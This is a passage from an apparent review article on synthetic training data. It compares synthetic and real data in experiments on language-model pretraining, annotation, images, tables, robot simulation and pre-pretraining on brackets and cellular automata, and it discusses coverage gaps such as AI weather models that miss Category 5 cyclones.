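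The synthetic comments suggest why. When Wu and Khatua asked a model to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media, it gave a balanced answer. With more elaborate instructions, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the post, described their feelings or explained how Reddit's voting system distorts what people see. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

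The researchers then measured how probable both kinds of comment were under Qwen3-8B, a language model trained on neither dataset. GPT-4o-mini's comments were about as probable as Qwen's own, although different companies made the two models. Real comments were less probable on average, and their probability varied much more. A second language model would therefore be a poor test of whether the synthetic comments were realistic, since it would assign high probability to much the same comments.

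The inputs can match perfectly here because the generator commented on real Reddit posts, but the responses differ, as with the simulator that used dry-road friction on ice. Each synthetic comment may be one a person could have written, but together they misrepresent how people respond.

The two reward curves are weaker evidence than they look, because Wu and Khatua scored each learner against its own kind of data. The curves show that synthetic comments are easier to imitate, but not how well the learner trained on them would have imitated real users. The learner trained on real comments hardly improved either, perhaps partly because of how the reward was calculated. If one person mocks a post and another sympathises, nobody can predict from the post alone which comment comes next, so even a perfect simulator would often produce something unlike the recorded comment. Comparing the whole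 range of responses would be a fairer test. But the experiment does show that developers who saw only the first curve would have believed their method worked.

### Weather models without the strongest storms

Recorded data with a gap can fail in the same way. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is a physically possible event missing from the record. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on a reanalysis of 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-step scale. They then tested the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

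Both versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Its training data included many weaker storms, but it didn't extrapolate from them. When the researchers removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

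This experiment isolates the effect of coverage, because both versions learned from the same reanalysis and removing the storms didn't make any of the remaining records less accurate. It also shows how an average can hide a failure. Strong cyclones make up so little of the world's weather that *D* is close to zero when the target distribution includes all of it, and the theorem correctly implies that their absence hardly affects the average error. For someone in the path of a Category 5 storm, the relevant target distribution consists only of such storms.

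Models trained on the full record have shown a similar weakness. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths from 2020 to 2024 better overall than models that calculate the weather from physical equations, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The physical models have an advantage on these storms because their equations hold for sudden turns as well as ordinary paths.

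Newer AI models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger relative advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But even after they were fine-tuned on a second dataset, their storms had about the same range of strengths as those in the reanalysis they first trained on. They therefore probably reproduce any errors in how the reanalysis represents strong storms.

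Simulation can also fill gaps in the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions that would send the storm west into the American coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm was considerably more intense than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar variants of four other hurricanes and suggest training data as one use for such storms. Nobody has observed these storms, so their accuracy depends on whether the weather model is still right under such extreme conditions.

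### Can developers find a gap without looking outside?

The generator's output alone can't show developers which cases are missing. A dry-road simulator produces the same million records whether the driver lives in Lapland or Sicily, so any statistic calculated from them will be the same for both drivers, even though the data are adequate for at most one. The learner's confidence doesn't show that the data are adequate either, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99% in games it was about to lose.

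Knowledge of the subject can sometimes reveal a gap without new observations. Anyone who knows that roads freeze can see that the simulator needs ice, and the laws of physics allow storms that nobody has recorded. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the adversary could find KataGo's weakness by computation alone, but it had to search deliberately for ways to win. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since its release in 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

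Otherwise developers need cases from the target distribution, though unlabelled ones are enough to estimate *D*. Ben-David and colleagues recommend training a classifier to tell training cases from target cases. With equal numbers of both, if the best classifier of a suitable kind has an error rate of *e*, the estimate is 1 − 2*e*. An error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives an estimate of 0, and an error rate of 10% gives 0.8. This test would reveal that the braking records contain no icy roads. It would miss a simulator that includes icy roads but uses the wrong friction for them, because the error affects only the answers, which the test doesn't use. It would also flag harmless differences, such as the look of a simulated kitchen.

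Someone has to compare answers with real outcomes to find the wrong ones. Matched trials are especially informative. In *SO-101 Bench*, a program succeeded in nine of nine trials in simulation but only three of nine in reality. The difference pointed to something specific about the bin, which someone could then weigh. Random trials are less helpful for rare cases, because even a large sample may include none of them. Developers have to anticipate a rare condition, such as icy roads, before they can test it separately, as Sun and colleagues did with Category 5 storms.

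A search for failures can find cases that nobody thought of, but it doesn't show how often they occur in use. KataGo's trouble with loops hardly matters to someone who uses it to review ordinary games, where loops almost never come up. However, opponents who know about the weakness can create loops on purpose. The theorem compares the training data with one fixed target distribution, but an opponent can change that distribution after training.

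## How do synthetic and real data compare in direct tests?

KataGo's trouble with loops shows how synthetic data can fail, but not whether real data would have done better. Researchers test this by training the same kind of model several times on equal amounts of data, changing only the data's source. They have done this most thoroughly with language models.

### Rewritten web text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by a team mostly from Meta, reports on more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, each trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The real text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without any quality filter. A language model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia, rewriting them as questions and answers, or writing textbook chapters on topics taken from them.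 The researchers measured each trained model's loss on English text from more than a dozen other sources.

Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on the original web text, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. Mixtures did best. When the training budget was large, a model trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text needed 5 to 10 times less training to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone.

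That factor sounds more dramatic than the difference in loss behind it. For a learner of fixed size, the researchers described the loss after training on *D* tokens as

*L*(*D*) = *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *B*, β and *E* are constants fitted to the results, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose β is 0.3 and the loss is still 0.2 above *E*. Five times as much data multiplies this gap by 5^−0.3, or about 0.62, which lowers the loss by only 0.08. Conversely, a mixture that lowers the loss by 0.08 saves four fifths of the data. The real text was also an easy rival, because developers normally filter web pages before training on them, and some of the benefit of rewriting may be a benefit of cleaning.

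Synthetic textbooks worked better when mixed with more real text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds stayed behind. This advantage seemed to shrink as models got larger, and the researchers' formulas predict that rewritten text alone will fall behind web text for large models. Those predictions are only a rough guide because they extend to models with 400 billion parameters, while the experiments used at most 3 billion.

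The team also compared how often individual tokens occur in the training and test data. Common Crawl was closer to the test texts than any of the synthetic datasets, but the mixtures produced better models. Matching the test texts' token frequencies more closely therefore wasn't enough to make a dataset the most useful.

### The style of rewriting

Niklaus and colleagues varied the rewriting instructions while keeping the source pages, the generator and the learner the same. The pages came from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and had high scores for educational value. Each learner trained on equal parts rewrites and original pages, except in the runs that used only rewrites.

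| What the generator wrote | Score with half real pages | Score with rewrites only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with solutions | 15.31 | 15.20 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 | 13.74 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 | Not tested |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 | 13.12 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 | 12.32 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 | Not tested |
| Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 | Not tested |
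| Summaries | 13.01 | Not tested |
| Textbook-like passages with the page's facts | 11.81 | Not tested |

How good these scores look depends on the real data used for comparison. Nearly every style beat its own source, the educational pages, which scored 11.82 alone. Only five of the nine styles beat DCLM, another carefully filtered web corpus, which scored 13.77. Even tutorials rewritten from pages of low educational value helped, raising the score from 11.82 to 12.99 when they replaced half of the educational pages.

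In another series of tests, Niklaus and colleagues used a better generator and raised the synthetic share from 10% to 90%. The average score for the four structured formats (problems, tables, question lists and tutorials) rose from 15.1 to 16.8 at a share of 60%, then stayed almost level. The Meta team had found that a share of about 30% rewritten text worked best, though its detailed search tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

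The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams measured different things. Meta's researchers tested how well a learner predicts ordinary human text, and a learner needs a lot of ordinary text for that. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made of questions, which resemble the structured rewrites. On SQuAD, which consists of questions about a given paragraph, the learner trained on mathematics problems scored 53.8, compared with 42.6 for DCLM. This test accounts for more than half of its overall lead. On HellaSwag, where the learner must recognise the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that happen to match a benchmark's format.

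Errors in the rewrites mattered little. In a sample of mathematics problems by Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 79% of the equations were correct. For SmolLM2, a small open model, only 57% were correct, and 23% of its problems contained no digits. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites averaged 16.55 across the four structured formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's rewrites, because 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the same ten characters. That is plausible, but the generators also differ in other ways. For example, SmolLM2's developers had specifically trained it to rewrite text.

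### Why SYNTH wins one comparison and loses another

SYNTH, the Wikipedia-based corpus from PleIAs, has done very well in one set of tests and badly in another. PleIAs had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples, then used them to train smaller generators based on Google's Gemma. One generator wrote questions about each passage, and another used that passage and a related one to write a chain of reasoning and an answer. About 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, so that models trained on SYNTH don't learn to always answer confidently.

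In *It's All Training*, PleIAs compared three models with about 600 million parameters each, the same design and the same number of training steps. One trained on the synthetic dataset SYNTH, one on the English Wikipedia (repeated about 17 times) and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model answered 42.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for the Wikipedia model and 25.1% for the PDF model. On open questions, they scored 24.3%, 10.2% and 13.5%, respectively.

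Niklaus and colleagues obtained the opposite result. Their model scored 10.03 when trained on SYNTH and 13.77 when trained on DCLM, and SYNTH was behind on all twelve benchmarks. The two papers report scores on different scales. Niklaus and colleagues' scores can't be plain accuracy percentages, because even the model trained on DCLM scored below 10 on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

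| | *It's All Training* | Niklaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.6 billion parameters, 48 layers | 1.2 billion parameters, 28 layers |
| Training | About 158 billion tokens, or two passes through SYNTH | About 21 billion tokens, less than one pass |
| Real data | Wikipedia or educational PDFs | DCLM, a filtered web corpus |
| Test format | A chat question without examples, with room to reason before answering | Three solved examples, then a text to complete |
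| Post-training | None for SYNTH; conversations and multiple-choice questions for the other two | None |

The test format probably explains much of the reversal. SYNTH consists of questions, reasoning in a special shorthand, and answers, and PleIAs tested its learner in the same format. The two learners trained on real text did not give valid multiple-choice answers at first, so PleIAs trained both on about 100 million more tokens of conversations and test questions. Niklaus and colleagues had learners complete plain text, which is much closer to web pages than to SYNTH. They included three examples in the prompt but gave the learners no extra training in the format.

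Limited coverage is another likely cause, because a selection of encyclopaedia articles leaves out many everyday facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, SYNTH scored less than half as high as DCLM in the tests by Niklaus and colleagues. PleIAs found similar gaps in its largest model, which declined to describe 20% of the people, places and things that had a source article in SYNTH and 67% of those that had none. When the model did answer, its precision (the share of its checkable claims that were right) was 82% for subjects with a source article and 62% for those without. A model of similar active size trained on web text had a precision of about 81% to 83% for both groups.

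The difference in training budgets may also matter, since PleIAs trained for much longer and its loss was still falling at the end. The written reasoning doesn't fully explain SYNTH's results, because a learner trained on SYNTH without it still scored 41.8% on multiple-choice questions and 22.0% on open ones. Neither team tested its learners in the other's format, so we can't say how much each of these differences contributed.

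The comparison with Wikipedia is still impressive, because SYNTH draws on only part of Wikipedia and the model trained on it did better than one trained many times over on the whole English edition. The open-ended questions are stronger evidence for this than the multiple-choice test, where the two rival models scored about as well as guessing, which may only be because they hadn't learned to choose a letter. The SYNTH model also took more processor time, about 2,400 hours including its share of generating the corpus, compared with roughly 1,000 for each rival. The 2,400 hours don't include the work done by Gemini.

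### When real text is scarce

All of these comparisons apply to cases where developers could have used more real text instead. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, studied what happens when they can't. They limited two learners to a tenth of the real text that would normally suit their size. One trained on this text repeatedly until it stopped improving. The other also received rewrites of the text, made by a generator that the researchers updated whenever the learner's progress stalled. For comparison, a third learner trained on as many tokens as the one with rewrites, all of them new real text. The table gives the average accuracy on nine tests.

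| Learner's parameters | Real text available | Repetition only | Repetition and rewrites | Unlimited new real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

On average, the two larger models did better with rewrites than with new real text. On HellaSwag, however, new real text was better at every model size. With 2 billion parameters, for example, the model scored 56.5% with new real text and 53.9% with rewrites.

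Yu and Xiong trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the current learner. When they removed the faithfulness reward in the experiment with 400 million parameters, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.5%. In a separate check of question-and-answer rewrites, 96% of the full system's outputs were faithful to their source, compared with 55% without the faithfulness reward. More accurate rewrites went together with a better learner here, unlike in the comparison of Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Removing the reward for good writing lowered accuracy to 47.9%, so writing quality mattered at least as much as faithfulness.

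The comparison with new real text slightly favors synthetic text. Yu and Xiong judged usefulness with FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. FLAN didn't overlap with the nine tests, but it contains similar kinds of questions, and the learner trained on new real text didn't benefit from it. Without the usefulness reward, accuracy was 49.1%, still well above the accuracy from repetition alone.

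Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, avoided this problem by measuring loss on held-out pages from the same web corpus, where knowing how to answer questions gives no special advantage. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real text. With careful repetition, its loss was 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of every page lowered the loss to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text. By that estimate, the rewrites replaced about 96 million new real tokens. The rewrites totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, or nearly 40 for each real token they replaced.

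The synthetic text was more useful when it was arranged differently. When the researchers joined all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original page at the end, the model did as well as one trained on 1.64 times as much real text. Splitting the original page into pieces and inserting a generated explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80. Much of the benefit came from longer training, because models could go through the real pages more times before they began to memorise them.

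### Labels written by people

Developers also use synthetic data to replace paid annotators. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested this substitution on eight datasets, four for judging whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a text. They gave GPT-3.5 the texts and a few human-made examples, and had it write new claims or questions with their answers. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on training sets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones.

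Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% often reduced it more than all the earlier replacements combined. Ashok and May studied this last step more closely, mostly with sets of 5,000 examples. On every dataset, a set with 125 human examples gave better results than a fully synthetic one.

To compare the value of human and synthetic examples, the researchers fitted the curve *y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁ log *x* to the performance *y* of models trained on *x* synthetic examples. They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to estimate how many synthetic ones would have had the same effect. For WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it would have taken more than 17,000. Human examples would therefore be cheaper there if each cost less than about 85 synthetic ones.

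Small gains change such figures greatly because, on a logarithmic curve, each further gain of the same size multiplies the data required by the same factor. If *a*₁ is 2 percentage points, a gain of 5 points corresponds to e^2.5, or about 12, times as much synthetic data. For one dataset of questions about fairy tales, the formula gives 200,000 extra examples, but Ashok and May advise against taking these numbers literally.

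The human examples may also have helped, regardless of their accuracy, because the same annotators wrote the test questions and had habits that GPT-3.5 didn't share. Their questions and answers were shorter, copied less from the text and mostly concerned its beginning. A model can pick up such habits from 125 examples, and some of the scoring methods penalise an answer for differing from the annotator's wording. Test questions written by different people would make the comparison fairer. GPT-3.5 may also have seen most of the datasets during its training, which could favour the synthetic data.

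GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the pattern was the same with GPT-4. In more recent experiments by Wen and colleagues, a pretrained model labelled its own training examples. The results suggest that human labels are less necessary for some tasks.

### Images

The best-known comparison for images is *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* by Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024). Earlier studies had reported that generated pictures can improve an image classifier, often after comparing a small real dataset with and without them. Geng and colleagues objected that developers could directly use the real pictures the generator had learned from.

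"The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images" compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with real ones from LAION-2B, the collection of about two billion captioned web images that Stable Diffusion was trained on. For each classification task, the researchers generated one set of suitable pictures and retrieved another from LAION-2B, then fine-tuned the same pretrained classifier on each set. Generated pictures helped with some tasks, but the retrieved pictures always did at least as well. The researchers traced part of the difference to visible flaws in the generated pictures and to wrong details, which matter for tasks such as distinguishing similar types of aircraft.

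Image generators have improved a lot since then, so the measured size of this gap is out of date. The reasoning behind the comparison still holds, because a generator has no information about aircraft beyond what its training data and other inputs contain. But it can combine that information in new ways, for example to show a rare aircraft in fog, whereas a search can only retrieve pictures that someone has taken. Ashok and May cite several other image studies from the same period, which found generated images promising but best used together with real ones.

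### Tables

For tables of numbers and categories, a learner that trained only on synthetic data has beaten methods fitted to real data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*. Their model, TabPFN, predicts a missing column, such as whether a patient has a disease, from the other columns. Its generator is a program that the researchers wrote, and no part of it had to learn from real tables. The training works as follows:

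1. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, with a random formula for each link.
2. It feeds random numbers through the network and records some of the resulting quantities as columns. It also adds complications found in real tables, such as missing values.
3. TabPFN sees all the columns for some rows. For the remaining rows, it has to predict one column from the others.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions, and the cycle starts again with a new table.

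After training on about 130 million such tables, TabPFN can predict the missing values in a real table directly from its complete rows, without further training. On real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it did better than the leading methods, which fit a new model to every table. For classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of these methods that had been tuned for four hours.

None of the synthetic tables describes anything real. TabPFN learned from them how to find patterns in a table, and the facts come from the rows its user supplies. A hospital that wants to predict a disease still needs records of real patients with correct diagnoses. The program that generated the tables also reflects what its designers knew about real ones, including which kinds of relationship are common and how data go missing.

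Real tables can still improve this training. In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), Garg, Ali and colleagues continued TabPFN's training on a small, carefully chosen collection of large real datasets. This substantially improved its average performance on 29 other real datasets. Larger collections of web tables helped less, which suggests that the quality of the real tables mattered more than their number.

### Generators that have already learned from real data

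Unlike TabPFN's generator, the language and image generators in the other comparisons had all trained on large amounts of real data. A model trained only on synthetic data can therefore still depend on real data through its generator. PleIAs emphasises that its SYNTH models needed 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than their competitors, but that count excludes the data Gemma and Gemini were trained on.

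This makes it hard to explain why synthetic text helps. Rewriting may make the facts on a page easier to learn. Or the generator may add knowledge from its own training, so that a model trained on its output benefits indirectly from real text that was not in the comparison models' training data.

Larger generators know more but mostly don't produce better data, which suggests that added knowledge isn't the main cause. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a generator with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion-parameter generator and sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 1 billion. Yu and Xiong's result supports the same conclusion, since a generator that was free to depart from its source made the learner worse.

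Kim and colleagues found that synthetic text from the same generator helped more when the learner had five times as many parameters. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, rewrites from SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, improved a learner with 6.2 billion. But parameter counts are a poor measure of knowledge here. SmolLM2 probably still contained far more knowledge than the larger learner, because it had trained on trillions of tokens and the learner on only 21 billion.

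A cleaner test would use a generator that has seen nothing the learner hasn't. Kim and colleagues came close to this by training learners on text from a model of the same design that had trained on the same 200 million real tokens. The generated text improved a single learner, but it brought no further benefit when they averaged the predictions of many learners. The estimated limit of the loss was 3.32 with the generated text and 3.31 without it. Rewrites by the outside generator lowered that limit by at least 0.12. We would expect this difference if the outside generator contributed knowledge, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did, because the model of the same design produced free samples rather than rewrites.

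Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites of the source texts, without a stronger generator. The source texts contained the facts, and the rewrites helped the model absorb them. The data processing inequality allows this when a learner hasn't yet extracted everything from its data. Both explanations are therefore probably right to some extent, but we can't tell from the experiments with strong outside generators how much each contributes.

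### The comparisons side by side

The last column lists where each synthetic dataset, or the learner that used it, got its connection to the world.

| Setting | Comparison | Result | Source of grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Rewritten pages and unfiltered web pages | Rewrites alone no faster; a one-third mixture 5 to 10 times faster at large budgets | Source pages and the generator's training data |
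| Textbooks, same experiments | Generated textbooks and unfiltered web pages | Textbooks alone clearly worse | Topics from web pages and the generator's training data |
| Structured rewrites, Niklaus and colleagues | Half rewrites, half real pages, against DCLM | 14.30 to 15.31 against 13.77 | Source pages and the generator's training data |
| SYNTH, *It's All Training* | SYNTH against Wikipedia and PDFs, open questions | 24.3% against 10.2% and 13.5% | Wikipedia articles and the training data of Gemma and Gemini |
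| SYNTH, Niklaus and colleagues | SYNTH against DCLM | 10.03 against 13.77 | The same |
| Scarce text, Yu and Xiong | Rewrites, repetition and new real text, 2 billion parameters | 58.6%, 54.5% and 57.8% | 4 billion real tokens, the generator's training data and FLAN |
| Scarce text, Kim and colleagues | 32 synthetic texts per page against repetition | Worth 1.48 to 1.80 times the real text | 200 million real tokens and the generator's training data |
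| Annotation, Ashok and May | Synthetic and human examples | Replacing 90% costs little, the last 10% a great deal | Real texts, human examples in the prompt and the generator's training data |
| Images, Geng and colleagues | Generated pictures and real ones from the generator's training set | Real pictures equal or better | The generator's training pictures |
| Tables, Hollmann and colleagues | TabPFN and methods fitted to each real table | TabPFN better on up to 10,000 rows | The designers' knowledge of tables and the real rows supplied in use |
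| Tables, Garg and colleagues | TabPFN with and without further training on real tables | Better with real tables | The same, plus the real training tables |

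## Can false or unrealistic data be useful for training?

TabPFN makes good predictions about real tables after training on tables that don't describe anything real. Offenhuber contrasts the rule of "garbage in, garbage out" with findings that improbable and even impossible observations can make a learner more robust. These results conflict with the rule less than they seem to, because a record has several parts and a learner may need only some of them to be right.

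### Unrealistic pictures with correct labels

In domain randomisation, developers vary a simulator's textures, lighting or physics, often far beyond what is plausible. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues hoped that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

The goal was for a robot to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. For every simulated training image, a program put the object and up to ten others in random places and moved the camera and the lights. It also gave each surface a random colour, a colour gradient or a checked pattern, so a cone might be pink and green on a table that fades from blue to orange. On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these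 detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Variety was essential, since accuracy dropped markedly with fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. When the training images showed the target alone, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

The colours in these images are unrealistic, but the geometry is correct. The labels are also correct, because they come from the exact position where the simulator placed the cone. Since colour doesn't predict the cone's position, the learner can lower its loss only by using shape and perspective, which work the same way in a real room.

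The braking simulator could benefit in the same way. If developers drew the friction coefficient μ at random between 0.05 and 3, the wrong formula that fitted the dry-road records would immediately fail to fit the new ones. No ordinary road has a coefficient of 3, but the record "20 m/s, 3, 6.8 m" still follows the correct equation and helps the learner find it.

He and Xu (2026) describe in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* how researchers extended the method from images to physics by varying masses, friction and delays, and eventually trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. They also describe a four-legged robot for which random physics wasn't enough, and researchers first had to simulate its motors more accurately. Randomisation changes the numbers in a simulator's equations, but it can't add an effect that the equations leave out.

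More recent experiments show which kinds of variation help. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a control model on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls, and tested it on a real two-armed robot. They ran over 10,000 real trials in all. The table gives the average success rate over the five tasks.

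| What varied in the simulated training data | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

The two most useful factors, table height and camera position, ordinarily differ between rooms. Much of the gain therefore came from better coverage, which needn't involve anything unrealistic. However, in one experiment, the average success rate rose from 15.4% to 21.0% when the background changed at every step of a movement instead of once per demonstration. Real backgrounds don't change this way, but the constant changes probably made it harder for the model to rely on the background.

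Jin and colleagues found that more realistic rendering also raised success on the real robot, with little further gain beyond a medium setting, and that extreme values for gravity, friction and bounce lowered it. In a much smaller test in *AffordSim* (2026), one control model put a banana on a plate in five of ten real trials after training with reconstructed backgrounds, and in four of ten after training with random textures. Without variation in the objects' positions, it succeeded only once. The method in *RoboRender* (2026) gives simulated images realistic surfaces and lighting, on the grounds that randomised images are incoherent and still don't match real materials. So unrealistic textures seem to be an easy way to stop a learner from relying on appearance, and realistic ones may work as well or better where developers can produce them.

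Randomisation can also make a learner too cautious. If the braking records vary μ but don't include it among the inputs, the learner has to predict a single stopping distance for a speed of 20 m/s, although the car needs seven times as far to stop on ice as on a dry road. He and Xu make a similar point about methods that train for the worst simulated conditions. Caution helps if the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise it reduces performance unnecessarily.

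### Brackets and cellular automata

A model can also train on data that contain no claims about the world. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on sequences of brackets before training them on text, which is called pre-pretraining. In their most effective artificial language, every opening bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". A model with a billion parameters trained on about 30 million tokens of this language, then on ordinary web text. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss as an identical model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone, or 33% fewer. By this measure, each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

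The rule behind the brackets mattered. In tests with a smaller model, random strings and repeating sequences made the later training on text worse. Sequences that matched how often one bracket followed another, but ignored the rule, helped less than sequences that followed it. Too much bracket training was also harmful.

Hu and colleagues proposed that training on brackets teaches a model to handle nested structure, which it can then use for grammar. They tested this on attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on text, and then disabled the other half. The model still predicted text better than models with a random half of their heads disabled, so it had apparently reused the heads it developed on brackets.

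*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) replaced the brackets with cellular automata on a 12 × 12 grid. Each cell had one of ten states, and a small network with random parameters determined its next state from its neighbourhood. Every sequence came from a different network, so the model had to infer a new rule each time instead of memorising one. Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences, then on text, mathematics or code. Their perplexity was typically 4% to 6% lower than that of models trained without the automata, and they reached those models' final perplexity with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Starting with the automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

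Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, since resetting them after the first stage hurt the model most. Training on the automata also produced many more induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and help the model predict that the same continuation will follow. This fits Finzi and colleagues' suggestion that a learner can reuse such components for seemingly unrelated data.

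These gains proved fragile. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested bracket languages with six natural languages and two ways of splitting text into tokens, using three random seeds for each combination. With their smallest models, brackets helped on all three seeds in 20 of 48 combinations and hurt on all three in 6. In the other 22, whether they helped depended on the seed. English gave the most consistent gains.

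Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found a more basic problem. They reproduced one of the automata experiments and got an improvement of 5.4%. Then they changed only the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, reducing their typical size from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and the difference between the two methods disappeared. (They didn't search again for the best amount of automata data under the new setting.)

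They also tested whether synthetic sequences are worth the computation. At equal compute, using brackets and automata never gave a lower loss on text than training on text alone, even when the researchers had to repeat the text because they had only 100 million tokens of it. Adding the sequences with extra compute helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not models that had a billion tokens. The models also lost their skill with brackets and automata once training on text began. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the loss on text.

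The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on brackets and then on 63 billion tokens of text averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks. Its counterpart trained without brackets averaged 62.0% after 84 billion tokens. The bracket stage used about 1% of the computation.

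Their results don't support the grammar explanation, because scores on a grammar test didn't consistently improve. The models did get better at repeating a list of words from earlier in a text. Three kinds of artificial sequence helped, and all three require finding a particular earlier position, such as that of the bracket the next one has to close. Learning to remove duplicates from a list, which requires only a record of what has already appeared, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

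Stern and colleagues object that this study, like the earlier ones, used only one way of setting the initial parameters. It also measured its gains in benchmark scores, whereas their main measure was loss. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage at larger scale would hold against a better-tuned alternative. The experiments do show that meaningless sequences can teach a model to look things up in its context, at least when it has seen little text. It is much less clear whether this is worth doing when text is plentiful.

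### Wrong reasoning and random rewards

Models can sometimes learn from worked solutions whose steps are wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took, and the route it found. In one version, they replaced each record with one from a different maze. The transformers trained on these examples still found routes about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

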